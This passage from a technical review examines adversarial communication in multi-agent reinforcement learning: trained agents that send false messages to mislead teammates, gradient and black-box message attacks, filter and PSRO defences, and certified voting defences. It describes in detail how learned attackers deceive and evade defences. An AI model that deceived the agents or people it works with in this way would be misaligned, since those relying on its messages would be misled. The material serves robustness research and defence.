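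- In coverage, six agents explore a 24 × 24 grid full of obstacles, and an agent earns 1 for each cell it enters that no agent has visited.
- In split coverage, six agents start in the left half of a grid and must pass through a single gap to reach the right half, where all the rewarded cells are.
- In path planning, 16 agents on a 12 × 12 warehouse floor head for separate goals. An agent earns 1 for each of the 50 steps it spends at its goal. The agents cannot see one another and no two may share a cell, so they need messages to stay out of each other's way.

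Agents within range of one another exchange messages, and the network can pass information on through several agents. The average returns per agent over 100 episodes were as follows:

| Task | Group | All cooperative | Selfish agent without messages | Selfish agent with messages | Team re-adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
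| Split coverage | Team | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Team | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Dividing the team's return with the communicating selfish agent by its all-cooperative return gives ratios of 0.68, 0.66 and 0.31. These ratios also include harm the selfish agent did by moving, such as taking cells that its teammates could have covered. The condition without messages helps to separate that harm from the harm done by messages. In coverage, each teammate lost 8.5 points to the selfish agent without messages and a further 13.0 with them. In path planning, its messages accounted for 19.1 of the 20.2 points lost.

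All-cooperative teams without communication averaged 63.2, 38.9 and 22.4 in the three tasks, more than the attacked teams in each. The team would apparently have done better with no channel than with one the selfish agent could use. The comparison is rough because the selfish agent's movements also hurt the attacked team and some scores vary widely between episodes.

To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network, using only the cooperative agents, to reconstruct an agent's observations from its messages. Its precision score, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.82, 0.66 and 1.00 for cooperative agents in the three tasks, but only 0.29, 0.11 and 0.32 for the selfish agent. A further analysis found that the selfish agent's messages gave its teammates a false picture of which cells the team had already covered, which makes it more likely that the low scores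 reflect lies rather than noise.

This attacker was trained to maximise its own reward, so it harmed the team only when doing so increased that reward. When Blumenkamp and Prorok put the selfish agent in one half of a divided grid and the team in the other, with messages still passing between them, it did not learn to deceive, and its messages did not affect either side's performance. An attacker rewarded for the team's failure would still have had a reason to lie there. The ratios above therefore shouldn't be read as estimates of the worst case. The attacker did have an unusual advantage, because its learning rule traced the effect of its messages through its teammates' policies, which requires access to their networks.

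When the team could learn again in the selfish agent's presence, it regained 91%, 96% and 93% of its all-cooperative return. The selfish agent ended up earning less than it had without sending messages, perhaps because its policy still relied on teammates believing it. Blumenkamp and Prorok conclude that adaptation neutralises the adversarial communication. That holds for this agent, but they did not train a new selfish agent against the re-adapted team. The left-or-right case shows why that test would be needed. An agent that knows its messenger always lies can succeed every time by doing the opposite of what it hears, but it will fail once the messenger starts telling the truth.

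### An attacker rewarded for the team's loss

Xue and colleagues gave their attacker the negative of the team's reward, with a small penalty for straying far from the original message. (They describe the attacks in Blumenkamp and Prorok's study as random noise, which is wrong, since the selfish agent learned its messages.) They picked one agent at random in each team, left its movements alone and trained its false messages with PPO. The targets were three communication methods:

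- CommNet gives each agent the average of the messages sent at the previous step. Xue and colleagues tested it on a hunt in which three predators chase six prey on a 7 × 7 grid. A catch requires at least two predators and earns 10 points. In one version a failed attempt costs nothing, and in the other it costs 0.5.
- TarMAC lets each agent weight incoming messages by how relevant they appear. The test was Traffic Junction, with up to five cars and one junction in the easy version, and up to 20 cars and four junctions in the hard one.
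- NDQ trains agents to send short messages that carry only what others need for their decisions. The tests were two StarCraft II battles. In one, three exploding units have to strike an enemy together before its medic can heal it. In the other, a scout that knows where four enemies are has to guide two fighters to them.

CommNet's return fell by 40% in the hunt without a penalty and by 33% in the hunt with one, for ratios of 0.60 and 0.67. The return did not obviously drop at the start of the attacker's training, when its messages were little more than random noise, so a test with noise alone would not have revealed the weakness. Gleave and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a game where one simulated robot tries to run past another. An opponent that moved at random or not at all won under 1% of the time, but a trained one won 86% of the time, mostly by lying on the ground in positions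 that confused the runner.

This attacker might have caused drops larger than the reported 40% and 33% if it had been trained for longer. Xue and colleagues stopped its training once the return had fallen to preset levels of 23 and 20 points, so that they could start training a defence. If those levels correspond to the reported drops, the clean returns were about 38 and 30.

The results for TarMAC are less dramatic. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five training runs:

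| Traffic Junction | Clean success | Under attack | Under attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 87.2 ± 4.7% | 96.4 ± 1.4% |
| Hard | 94.9 ± 0.2% | 88.8 ± 7.3% | 93.2 ± 8.1% |

The attack clearly worked on the easy version, where the ratio was 0.87. On the hard version the ratio was 0.94, but the interval for the success rate under attack includes the clean success rate, so the attack may have had no effect. One false sender among up to 20 cars also sends a smaller share of the messages than one among five. NDQ's win rate fell sharply in both battles.

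### A filter, and an attacker that learns to get past it

The defence is a two-part filter between the senders and the receivers. A detector estimates the probability that each message is malicious and flags it with that probability. A reconstructor then replaces each flagged message with an estimate of the original. The detector learns from both the team's return and labels that identify the false messages. The reconstructor learns by comparing its output with the original message. Both the labels and the originals are easy to obtain in a simulator. The reconstructor also trains on honest messages, which it should leave unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm.

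While the filter trained, the attacker kept sending false messages but stopped learning. CommNet's return climbed back towards its clean level, and NDQ's win rates recovered to about 60% and 55%. The filter needed both its detector and its reconstructor. Performance stayed poor when Xue and colleagues replaced the reconstructor with a random message generator, or the detector with a random choice of which message to reconstruct.

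They then froze the filter and retrained the attacker against it. CommNet's return fell by around 30% in the hunt without a penalty and 20% in the one with a penalty, and NDQ's win rate also dropped significantly. If the filter had brought CommNet almost back to its clean return, the ratios of attacked to clean return after this second attack were about 0.70 and 0.80, compared with 0.60 and 0.67 without the filter. The filter therefore helped, but far less than its near-complete recovery against the first attacker suggested, because most of that recovery came from learning to handle that particular attacker's messages.

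Physical attacks follow the same pattern. Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim against the attacker that had beaten it, and the victim learned to cope with that attacker. Repeating the attack produced a new attacker that beat the retrained victim, this time by physically getting in its way. Ma and colleagues also found that retraining was not enough to counter their attackers.

### Training against a growing set of attackers

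Xue and colleagues responded by training filters and attackers in turn and keeping all of them. Their method builds on Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a general technique for games too large to solve directly:

1. Start with a small set of filters and a small set of attackers.
2. Run every filter against every attacker and enter the team's average return in a table.
3. Solve the table as a game in which the attacker loses whatever the team gains. The solution gives each side a set of probabilities for choosing among its policies, such that neither side can do better by changing its own probabilities. This is a Nash equilibrium of the small game.
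4. Train a new attacker against the current mixture of filters, and a new filter against the current mixture of attackers.
5. Add both to the sets and repeat until the new policies bring no improvement or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

In the left-or-right case with one messenger, suppose the agent starts with the policy "follow" and the attacker with "tell the truth". The attacker's best reply to "follow" is "lie", and the agent's best reply to "lie" is "do the opposite". The attacker can beat that by telling the truth again. In the solution, each side chooses between its two policies with equal probability, which gives a success rate of 0.5. Neither side can improve on this with a new policy, so the procedure stops.

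The agent now succeeds half the time, as it would by guessing, whether the messenger is honest or a trained liar. Its robustness ratio is therefore 1.0, even though the channel has become useless. With a single messenger, the agent has nothing to check a message against, and more training cannot change that. With three messengers and one liar, the same procedure could teach the agent to follow the majority, with no loss in performance. How much PSRO can achieve therefore depends on whether the agents have other information that exposes a false message.

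Xue and colleagues compared the PSRO defence, a mixture of filters, with a single filter trained in the ordinary way. The scores are the team's expected return, and higher is better:

| Method | Task | Single filter | PSRO mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | Hunt, no penalty | 40.74 ± 0.23 | 41.75 ± 0.00 |
| CommNet | Hunt, penalty 0.5 | 31.91 ± 0.94 | 35.38 ± 1.28 |
| TarMAC | Easy traffic | −4.24 ± 0.08 | −4.08 ± 0.04 |
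| TarMAC | Hard traffic | −9.80 ± 0.08 | −9.33 ± 0.29 |
| NDQ | Three exploding units | 11.32 ± 0.15 | 12.36 ± 0.26 |
| NDQ | Scout and two fighters | 16.33 ± 0.54 | 17.70 ± 0.16 |

The mixture did better in all six tasks, and none of the intervals overlap. The gains are modest, at 2% to 11% in the four tasks with positive returns. These scores are reported without clean returns, so we can't calculate robustness ratios from them. CommNet's scores here are higher than the clean returns of about 38 and 30 inferred earlier, which suggests that the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

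A more serious gap is that Xue and colleagues do not report freezing the finished mixture and training a new attacker against it, the test that had revealed the single filter's weakness. PSRO includes a version of this test, since each round trains a new attacker against the current mixture. If the last attacker gained nothing, that would be decent evidence that attackers of this kind could no longer make easy gains. But PSRO can also stop because it reaches its round limit, and the reported scores do not show how much the last attacker gained. The scores support the claim that training against many attackers works better than training against one, but they do not measure the mixture's zero-shot robustness.

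Xue and colleagues also tried two attackers, adding a fourth agent to each StarCraft team so that the attackers would not be a majority. The two attackers became effective in fewer training steps than a single attacker had, and the filter needed many more steps to restore the team's performance. With four exploding units, the PSRO mixture scored 15.86 and the single filter scored 15.50, though the intervals overlap slightly. With a scout and three fighters, the mixture scored 18.39 and the single filter 17.03.

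In further runs on the original tasks with two attackers, TarMAC's return with the PSRO mixture was −0.70 in easy traffic and −0.90 in hard traffic, far better than the −4.08 and −9.33 it scored with one attacker. A second attacker should not help the team, so the two sets of runs probably used different scales or settings. Readers can still rank the two defences within each set, but they can't compare the sets to measure how much harm the second attacker did.

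## Tests with random or computed messages, and attackers with limited access

Training an attacker can take longer than training the team did, and a tester has to repeat it for every new team. Attacks that need less computation replace messages with random values, shuffle them, or compute a harmful change directly from the receiver's network. They can expose a weak team quickly, but a team that survives them may still fail against a better attacker.

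### Random, permuted and swapped messages

A heuristic attack produces false messages by a fixed rule. Sun and colleagues test their voting defence against several such attacks. In FoodCollector, a game in which nine agents search for food of their own colour, the attacker sends random values from the range that honest messages use. In InventoryManager, ten distributors tell one another how much demand they have seen for three products, and the attacker permutes, swaps or flips these figures.

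A message's distance from the original does not determine how much damage it does, although Sun and colleagues consider random messages a strong attack already because they can be far from the original. Suppose a receiver goes wrong only when two particular bits of a 16-bit message flip. Flipping two bits at random changes that pair once in 120 messages on average, while an attacker that has learned which pair matters flips it every time. Random errors also tend to cancel out over an episode. A predator sent left at one step and right at the next stays roughly where it was, but consistently false messages lead it away from the prey.

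Wu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, compared random and learned bit flips on teams that exchange 16-bit messages. In one simulated hunt, the predators see the prey only when it is near. Random flips barely changed their reward, regardless of the number of bits flipped, because the predators could rely on their own observations. A learned attacker that flipped the same number of bits lowered the reward, and the predators ignored even prey they could see. Testing with only random flips would have given this team a robustness ratio close to 1.

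Tu and colleagues found the same contrast in vehicles that share sensor information to detect objects. Uniform noise had no effect on detection, but computed changes within the same size limit nearly destroyed it. To see why, suppose the receiver's score for the correct answer depends on 300 message values, each with weight w, and the attacker can change each value by at most ε. Most random changes cancel out, so uniform noise typically shifts the score by wε√(300/3) = 10wε. An attacker that knows the weights can push every value in the harmful direction and shift the score by 300wε, which is 30 times as much. For d values the factor is √(3d), so the advantage of computed attacks over noise grows with message length.

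Random messages are still a reasonable test of accidental faults, since a broken sensor's errors aren't optimized to do the most harm. If a team fails under random messages, the tester has found a serious weakness with very little effort.

### Changing an action and harming the team

An attacker with access to the victim's network can compute a gradient, which shows how much, and in which direction, a small change to each number in a message would alter the network's output. Standen and colleagues base their attack entirely on gradients. Their attacker changes messages on their way to a single victim and may move each one a distance of at most 1 from the original. It finds the change using a standard method called projected gradient descent, taking 20 small steps that each follow the current gradient.

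The attacker also needs a goal for these steps. The victims use Q-learning, so for each action a their network outputs Q(a), an estimate of the return from taking that action. Let p(a) = e^Q(a) / Σ_b e^Q(b), which converts the estimates into probabilities, and let D(a) = max Q − Q(a), the return the victim expects to lose by choosing a over its best action. Standen and colleagues compare three goals, or losses, each of which the attacker tries to increase:

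- The untargeted loss, the usual choice in earlier work, is −log p(a*), where a* is the victim's preferred action. Increasing it makes that action less likely, whatever replaces it.
- The maximum loss is log p(a_w), where a_w is the action the victim rates worst. (This follows the paper's description in words, which its printed formula doesn't quite match.)
- The weighted loss is Σ D(a) log p(a) / Σ D(a). It favours every inferior action in proportion to how bad the victim thinks it is.

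Suppose a predator can join a charge from the left (Q = 3), join it from the right (2.9), wait (0.5) or charge alone (0). The untargeted attack will probably make it join from the right, which counts as a successful attack but barely hurts the team. The maximum loss pushes the predator toward charging alone, which would hurt the team much more, but that action's Q-value is so far below the best one that the attack may not change the predator's choice at all. The weighted loss puts 54% of its weight on charging alone and 45% on waiting, so the attack can succeed through whichever bad action is easier to induce.

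Gradients also determine which messages the attacker alters and when. For each message, Standen and colleagues add up the absolute values of the loss gradient over the message's numbers. A large sum means that small changes to the message can change the loss a lot. The attacker selects the messages with the largest sums, picks the agent whose selected messages have the largest total, and alters those messages when that total exceeds a threshold.

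The choice of loss therefore also affects the timing of attacks, which probably explains an otherwise odd result in Traffic Junction. Cars there can only stop or go, so all three losses push towards the same action. Yet in the larger version, attacks on about half the steps lowered the return from −28.2 to only about −31 with the untargeted loss, and to below −210 with either of the others. With two actions, the untargeted gradient is proportional to the probability of the action the car is not taking, so it is largest when the car is nearly indifferent and a mistake does the least harm. The gradients of the other two losses are proportional to the probability of the preferred action, so they favour moments when the car is sure of its choice and an error is more likely to cause a collision.

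### Results over thirty scenarios

The study covers five environments: the navigation task, the small and large versions of Traffic Junction, and two hunts with three predators and six prey. One hunt allows moves in four directions, and the other adds diagonal moves and positions off the grid. In each environment, one team shared full observations and another used messages learned with RIAL. Attacks occurred at about 25%, 50% or 75% of steps, giving 30 scenarios in total.

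The comparison was with six older timing rules from attacks on single agents. One of them, for example, strikes when the gap between the highest and lowest Q is large. Each rule also selected the victim, while the messages were chosen at random and altered using the untargeted loss. With observation sharing and attacks at about 75% of steps, the rewards were:

| Task | No attack | Lowest under the new attacks | Lowest under an older rule |
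|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Hunt, four directions | 42.4 | 31.4 | 32.7 |
| Hunt with diagonals | 35.6 | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| Small junction | −1.33 | −18.3 | −16.6 |
| Large junction | −28.2 | −190.4 | −261.1 |

Standen and colleagues report that the new attacks had the greatest impact in half of the 30 scenarios, with a mean improvement of 42% over the older rules. That average excludes the scenarios where the new attacks did not come first. In the large junction, for instance, an older rule did far more damage at the highest attack rate. The maximum-loss attack there did less harm at 75% of steps (−177.6) than at 50% (−218.4). An attacker allowed to attack at 75% of steps could choose to attack at only 50%, so the attack at the higher rate was not the worst possible one.

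Ranking messages by gradient did at least as well as choosing them at random in 29 of the 30 scenarios, though in some of those 29 the difference was not statistically significant. In the diagonal hunt with the weighted loss, ranking lowered the reward from 20.8 to 17.1. In the large junction, it made no clear difference. The new losses did not always help either. In the four-direction hunt, the untargeted loss did slightly more damage than both of them.

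RIAL teams were much harder to hurt. The new attacks had no significant effect on them in the four-direction hunt or the large junction, although older rules cut the reward from 38.8 to 36.6 in the hunt and from −25.8 to −32.8 in the junction. No attack significantly reduced the number of prey caught in either hunt or raised the number of collisions in the small junction. Attacks that lowered rewards in these tasks did so by delaying the team. In the diagonal hunt, for example, the maximum-loss attack lowered the reward from 35.5 to 29.7.

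These results are weak evidence that RIAL itself is robust, because the limit on the size of changes protected it. RIAL's messages in these tests were pairs such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at least 2 apart, so an attacker restricted to a distance of 1 could not turn one valid message into another. Standen and colleagues point out that a receiver could remove small changes by correcting each message to the nearest valid one, so the attacker would have to replace whole messages. An attacker free to do that might have hurt the RIAL teams far more. The RIAL teams may also have relied less on their messages, which only a no-communication baseline could reveal.

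### More honest senders weaken an attack

The vehicles of Tu and colleagues send one another intermediate outputs of their neural networks, and each receiver combines them to detect the objects around it. The attacker knows the receiver's network and computes its changes by gradient. Detection quality, measured as average precision out of 100, was as follows when the attackers coordinated:

| Vehicles in total | No attack | One attacker | Two attackers | Three attackers |
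|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | – | – |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 28.3 | 12.1 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 54.5 | 35.1 |

With one attacker, the ratio of attacked to clean precision rises from 0.09 with two vehicles to 0.58 with four and 0.82 with six, because each extra honest message dilutes the false one. The share of attackers alone doesn't determine precision. When half the vehicles were attackers, precision was 7.6 with two vehicles, 28.3 with four and 35.1 with six. A robustness figure therefore needs to be reported with both the number of attackers and the size of the team.

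With six vehicles and one attacker, precision fell to 41.8 when the receiver averaged the messages, but only to 86.3 when its network combined them by medians. Without an attack, the median version scored 90.8, about two points below the standard version, because taking a median discards some information. With three attackers among six vehicles, precision was 51.6 when each attacker computed its changes separately and 35.1 when they worked together.

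Tu and colleagues also trained the detector against one attacker and tested it against more, and the training carried over with some loss. With four vehicles, the detector scored 75.3 against three attackers, compared with 12.1 for the untrained version and 88.5 for a detector trained against three.

None of this involved reinforcement learning, and average precision doesn't measure what a vehicle does next. A missed object might make no difference to the vehicle's route, or it might cause a crash. The dilution effect should carry over to any team whose agents average their messages, though the numbers may differ.

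### Attackers that know less

The same detector can look fragile or robust depending on what the attacker knows. With two vehicles, an attacker with full access to the receiver's network lowered precision from 82.2 to 7.6. Tu and colleagues then tested an attacker without this access, which trained its own copy of the network with the same architecture and data and used it to compute the changes to its messages. Precision fell only to 81.3, because two networks trained separately can encode the same information in different ways. When the attacker could also intercept messages, it trained its copy to produce similar ones, and the strongest version of this attack lowered precision to 71.8. As fractions of the original precision, the three results are 0.09, 0.99 and 0.87, with the same detector and the same limit on the size of changes. A team with a learned message code can therefore seem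 safe because the attacker has not seen the code.

An attacker that captures one agent gets part of the way there. Ma and Li (2023), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack on Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker read the model of the agent it controls and nothing else. The attacker treats that agent as a stand-in for its victims:

1. It takes the messages its agent received at the previous step, since the current ones have not arrived yet.
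2. It computes which small changes to those messages would make its own agent less likely to choose its preferred action.
3. It averages these changes over the senders and adds the result, limited to 0.3 per number, to its own outgoing message.

This should work best when teammates share the same policy, since what misleads one agent will then probably mislead another. In a task where two agents using CommNet had to reach a stationary prey on a 3 × 3 grid, the computed attack lowered the win rate from 100% to 72.8%, averaged over five runs. The learned attack of Xue and colleagues, under the same size limit, lowered it only to 98.0%. Testing with only the learned attack would have given a ratio of 0.98, although the team's worst-case ratio was at most 0.73. The test was tiny, with a single honest agent, but it shows that a learned attack is not always stronger than a computed one.

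Wu and colleagues' attacker has no access to the team's models or reward, only to recordings of what the agents observed, sent and did. It first trains a copy of each agent to imitate the recorded actions. In place of the team's reward, it uses −(1/N) Σⱼ log p̂ⱼ(aⱼ), where p̂ⱼ(aⱼ) is the probability that the copy of agent j assigns to action aⱼ. With one agent, this reward is 0.11 for an action the copy takes 90% of the time and 3.0 for one it takes 5% of the time. Using only the recordings and the copies, the attacker then learns which bits to flip so that the copies end up in high-reward situations. Each flip incurs a small penalty.

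This substitute reward is based on the assumption that competent agents seldom do things that hurt them, so unusual behaviour must be bad for the team. Like the untargeted loss, it can reward harmless changes when the team has several good options. Still, in all three simulated tasks, the learned flips did more harm than the same number of random ones. In one task, three predators that can see the prey guide two capturers that cannot. The attacker drove the capturers away from the prey by flipping about 7.5% of the bits. Its advantage over random flips shrank when it flipped fewer bits.

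The attacker still has to record the whole team and, during the attack, read every agent's observations and messages. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the team might notice someone collecting this much data. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* also builds stand-ins from recorded observations and actions, but uses them to alter what the agents observe.

Attackers with less access can sometimes do as much damage as those with more. Andam and colleagues compared attacks that alter observations rather than messages on 22 simulated tasks. Their Misalign attack reads the agents' observations but not their actions. It learns to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then makes small changes that spoil these predictions, so that the agents disagree about their surroundings. A second attack has no access to observations or actions and pushes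 each agent's observations in a different direction. In six of ten food-gathering tasks, at least one of these attacks matched or beat an attack that imitates the team's policy from recorded observations and actions. Misalign needed as few as 1,000 recorded steps. Sending conflicting messages to different teammates might exploit the same need for agreement, but the study did not test this.

Andam and colleagues also found that attacks made some episodes nearly four times as long. A ratio based on whether the team eventually succeeds would not reflect this harm or the delays in Standen and colleagues' RIAL hunts.

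### Cost, realism and strength

| Attack | What it needs | Situation it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Random or shuffled messages | A way to alter messages | Faults or crude interference |
| Computed from the victim's network | The network's weights and some computation at each attacked step | An insider or stolen software |
| Computed from one captured agent | That agent's weights | A captured robot |
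| Learned from recordings | The whole team's observations, messages and actions | An eavesdropper with wide access |
| Trained against the frozen team | Often millions of steps with the team or a simulator | An attacker with a copy of the system |

Attack strength does not reliably follow this order, as Ma and Li's result shows. In theory, a trained attacker's main advantage is that it can plan. A gradient attack uses Q-values, which estimate future return assuming the victim acts normally from the next step on, so it cannot account for a false message that has no effect now but makes a later one more damaging. Standen and colleagues did not include a trained attacker in their comparison, so their results don't show how much planning helps in practice.

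It makes sense for testers to start with attacks that take little compute and to train an attacker only if the team withstands them. The lowest ratio measured at a given budget is the one to report, whichever attack produced it.

### Evidence from physical robots

Of these studies, only that of Wu and colleagues put an attack on messages to the test with physical robots. They used the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can operate remotely, where small two-wheeled robots drive on a table 130 cm by 90 cm. They ran three episodes per setting, with these average rewards:

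| Task | Random flips | Learned flips |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted predators guide blind capturers | −0.18 | −0.71 |
| Hunt with limited sight | −0.02 | −0.78 |
| Speaker tells listener where to go | −0.21 | −0.43 |

(The figures for the hunt with limited sight are averages of the four robots' individual scores, because the paper's own average for the learned attack appears to be copied from the task with blind capturers.)

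The learned flips did more harm in every task, so the effect is not confined to simulation. Its size is harder to judge, and three episodes are very few. Wu and colleagues state that the learned attack reduced the reward by 201% on the robots and 465% in simulation compared with random flips, but percentages mean little when the starting reward is as close to zero as −0.02. The robot results also compare the two attacks only with each other, so they don't give a robustness ratio.

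The experiment assumes that the attacker has already broken into the channel. Tu and colleagues used sensor data from real drives but simulated the other vehicles' viewpoints. None of these studies tested an attack on a team in actual use.

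## A proof for voting over subsets of messages, and its test

Testing a team against attacks can only give an upper bound on its worst-case robustness. Sun and colleagues prove lower bounds for a defence called Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), in which an agent chooses its action by a vote over many small subsets of its messages. The proof holds however the attacker chooses its false messages.

### The method

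At each step, an agent in a team of N receives N−1 messages. The designer picks k, the number of messages the agent will read at once.

1. In the training phase, the agent draws k of its messages at random at each step, ignores the rest, and acts on its own history and those k messages. All messages are honest, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy.
2. In the testing phase, the agent runs this frozen policy on every possible subset of k messages and records the action that each subset leads to.
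3. If the actions are discrete, such as moves in eight directions, the agent takes the one with the most votes. If they are continuous, such as an acceleration along two axes, it takes the median along each axis.

A false message can affect only the votes of subsets that contain it. Levine and Feizi earlier used random subsets in a similar way to protect image classifiers. Sun and colleagues extend the idea to continuous outputs and to tasks with many steps.

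AME trains only one policy per agent, so training takes no more computation than usual. Testing takes more, because the agent runs the policy once per subset at every step. With nine agents and k = 2, that is 28 runs per step, but with 30 agents and k = 5, it is 118,755.

### Counting the honest subsets

There are (N−1 choose k) subsets. If C messages are false, (N−1−C choose k) subsets contain only honest messages, and the attacker can influence all the others.

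With N = 9 and C = 2, an agent receives six honest messages and two false ones. For k = 2 there are 28 pairs. Fifteen are fully honest, twelve combine an honest message with a false one, and one consists of both false messages, so the attacker touches 13. The counts for other values, again with nine agents, are as follows:

| k | All subsets | Honest, C = 1 | Honest, C = 2 | Honest, C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
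| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 56 | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 70 | 35 | 15 | 5 |

The guarantee for continuous actions requires that more than half of the subsets contain no false messages. The largest subset size k that meets this condition is 3 with one false message, 2 with two and 1 with three. With k = 3 and two false messages, only 20 of the 56 subsets contain no false messages, so the condition fails. With k = 1, each subset is a single message, so the condition holds whenever fewer than half of the messages are false.

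### The guarantee for discrete actions

If the winning action has more votes than there are touched subsets, at least one honest subset voted for it. For example, if 13 pairs are touched and an action gets 14 votes, at least one of those votes must come from an honest pair. The agent can check this condition at every step without knowing which messages are false, because it needs only the vote count and an upper limit on C.

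Requiring only one honest vote is a weak safeguard, though. Suppose that 13 honest pairs tell a predator to join the hunt from the left, one tells it to wait and one tells it to charge alone. If the attacker gets all 13 touched pairs to vote for charging alone, that action wins by 14 votes to 13. It passes the check, although 14 of the 15 honest pairs recommended something else. The attacker cannot introduce an action that no honest pair supports, but it can sometimes choose among the actions that at least one honest pair supports. The honest pairs' choice is certain to win only when all 15 agree.

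The guarantee for the return builds on this. If the vote passes the check at every step, each action under attack is one that the subset policy would have taken on some honest subset. The whole episode could therefore have happened without an attacker, if the random draws had picked those subsets. Its return cannot be lower than the worst return the subset policy can get with honest messages:

lowest return of the vote under attack ≥ lowest return of the subset policy without attack.

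Sun and colleagues' full paper also requires honest subsets to outnumber those containing a false message. The workshop version by Sun, Zheng and colleagues, *Certifiably Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Communication*, omits this requirement, and the proof doesn't use it. The requirement is still useful because, without it, the agent could have no guarantee when it is under attack. With k = 3 and two false messages, an action needs 37 votes to pass the check, but only 20 subsets are honest, so an attacker that controls the other 36 can always keep the winner below 37. With k = 2, the honest pairs can reach the required 14 votes on their own.

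### The guarantee for continuous actions

Voting is of little use for continuous actions because two subsets rarely lead to exactly the same acceleration. AME instead takes the median along each axis. If more than half of the subsets are honest, this median lies between the lowest and highest values from honest subsets.

To see why, suppose that all 13 touched pairs propose values above every honest one. The 15 honest values are then the lowest of the 28, and the median is the average of the 14th and 15th, the two highest honest values. The attacker can push the action towards the top of the honest range but not beyond it. With k = 3, the median of 56 values is the average of the 28th and 29th. The honest values fill the first 20 places, so the attacker controls both of those values and can move the action outside the honest range.

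Sun and colleagues argue that actions within this range are usually fairly safe. If some honest subsets lead to a speed of 40 mph and others to 50, 45 should be fine. They acknowledge exceptions, and it's easy to think of one. If half of the honest subsets lead a robot to pass a tree on the left and half on the right, a value in between may send it into the tree.

Because the median can be an action that no honest subset proposed, the return guarantee needs an extra term. Let ε_R be the largest difference in immediate reward between any two actions in the honest range, and let ε_P measure the largest difference in where they lead: the absolute differences between the probabilities of each next state, added up. V_max is the largest absolute expected return from any state under any policy. Then, from every state s,

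return under attack ≥ clean return of the subset policy − (ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ).

The proof compares the two returns one step at a time. At each step, differences in reward add at most ε_R to the gap between the returns, and differences in where the actions lead add at most γ V_max ε_P. The gap from the next step onward is also added, discounted by γ. Summing this series gives the division by 1 − γ.

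This bound is often too loose to use. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, V_max is 100. With ε_R and ε_P both equal to 0.01, the subtracted term is (0.01 + 0.99)/0.01 = 100, the largest possible return, so the bound guarantees nothing. With γ = 0.9, V_max is 10 and the subtracted term is 1, so the bound is informative. Sun and colleagues say that the gap is smaller when the environment is relatively smooth, but ε_P is a poor measure of smoothness. In a simulator without randomness, two accelerations that leave a robot in positions a millimetre apart give ε_P its maximum value of 2, because the next states are certain to differ.

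### Why the robustness ratio can still fall below 1

Sun and colleagues summarise the guarantee on their workshop poster by saying that the attacked return is approximately equal to the subset policy's natural return. Their theorems are weaker. For discrete actions, the theorems compare the attacked return with the return of the worst honest episode, while the robustness ratio divides by the average return of honest episodes.

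Suppose the voting team averages a return of 80 without attackers, and the worst honest episode of its subset policy scores 50. The certificate then guarantees a ratio of at least 50/80, or about 0.63. If a plain team that reads all its messages averages 90 without attackers, the guaranteed return is only 0.56 of that average.

The return of the worst honest episode also reflects bad luck unrelated to messages, such as a difficult starting position. This makes the certificate nearly useless for win rates. A loss scores 0 and a win 1, so if the subset policy can lose even one honest episode in a thousand, its worst return is 0 and the certificate guarantees no wins.

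FoodCollector, one of Sun and colleagues' own tasks, has much the same problem. An episode lasts 200 steps, and an agent loses 0.5 points at each step until it has eaten all its food, so one that never finishes scores −100 before discounting. If the subset policy can fail to finish even with honest messages, the guaranteed return is −100 or lower, about what an agent would get by standing still.

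Sun and colleagues suggest estimating the worst honest return by running the subset policy during training. The worst of a limited number of episodes is usually better than the true worst, so the estimate is not a guaranteed bound. The same proof supports a tighter bound on averages, since the expected return under attack is at least what the agent would get if an adversary picked its honest subset at every step. But computing this bound requires finding the worst such adversary, and after training one, a stronger one may still exist.

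### Where the guarantee stops

The proof requires that fewer than half of the messages be false. With four false messages out of eight, even k = 1 gives no honest majority. If four honest messages place the prey in the north and four false ones place it in the south, the receiver sees the same messages as it would if the northern four were false and the southern four honest, so it needs other information, such as its own observations, to tell which group is honest.

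*Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) argues that such defences are restricted in complex scenarios because they assume a limited number of corrupted channels. It proposes a different certificate for policies trained with a method called CroMAC. The designer of an AME team also has to guess C in advance, because the guess determines the largest suitable k.

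For discrete actions, the guarantee does not hold at any step where no action gets enough votes. This can happen when several actions are about equally good and the votes from subsets of uncorrupted messages split between them, in which case losing the guarantee may do little harm. The guarantee depends only on vote counts, not on how much worse one action is than another.

A more basic requirement is that honest messages overlap in content. Sun and colleagues start from the observation that honest senders often have overlapping information and so suggest similar decisions. Suppose instead that only two of the eight senders have seen the agent's food, and no one is lying. Their reports appear in 13 of the 28 pairs, the same number that two liars would affect. The median must then lie within the range of actions proposed from the other 15 pairs, which contain no information about the food.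 The rule that stops two liars from controlling the action therefore also stops two honest witnesses from doing so. With discrete actions, the witnesses can still win if the votes from the other 15 pairs are split among different actions, but a win is not guaranteed.

Memory is another weak point in the proof. The proof compares an agent's actions on honest and false messages given the same history, so it applies directly if the history contains only what the agent itself saw and did. In FoodCollector, each agent also stores the latest message from every teammate. An attacker that corrupts the same two senders throughout can falsify at most two stored messages. But the budget also allows an attacker to switch senders from step to step, which might leave more than two false messages in storage, and the count of 13 would then be too low.

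### Tests on three tasks

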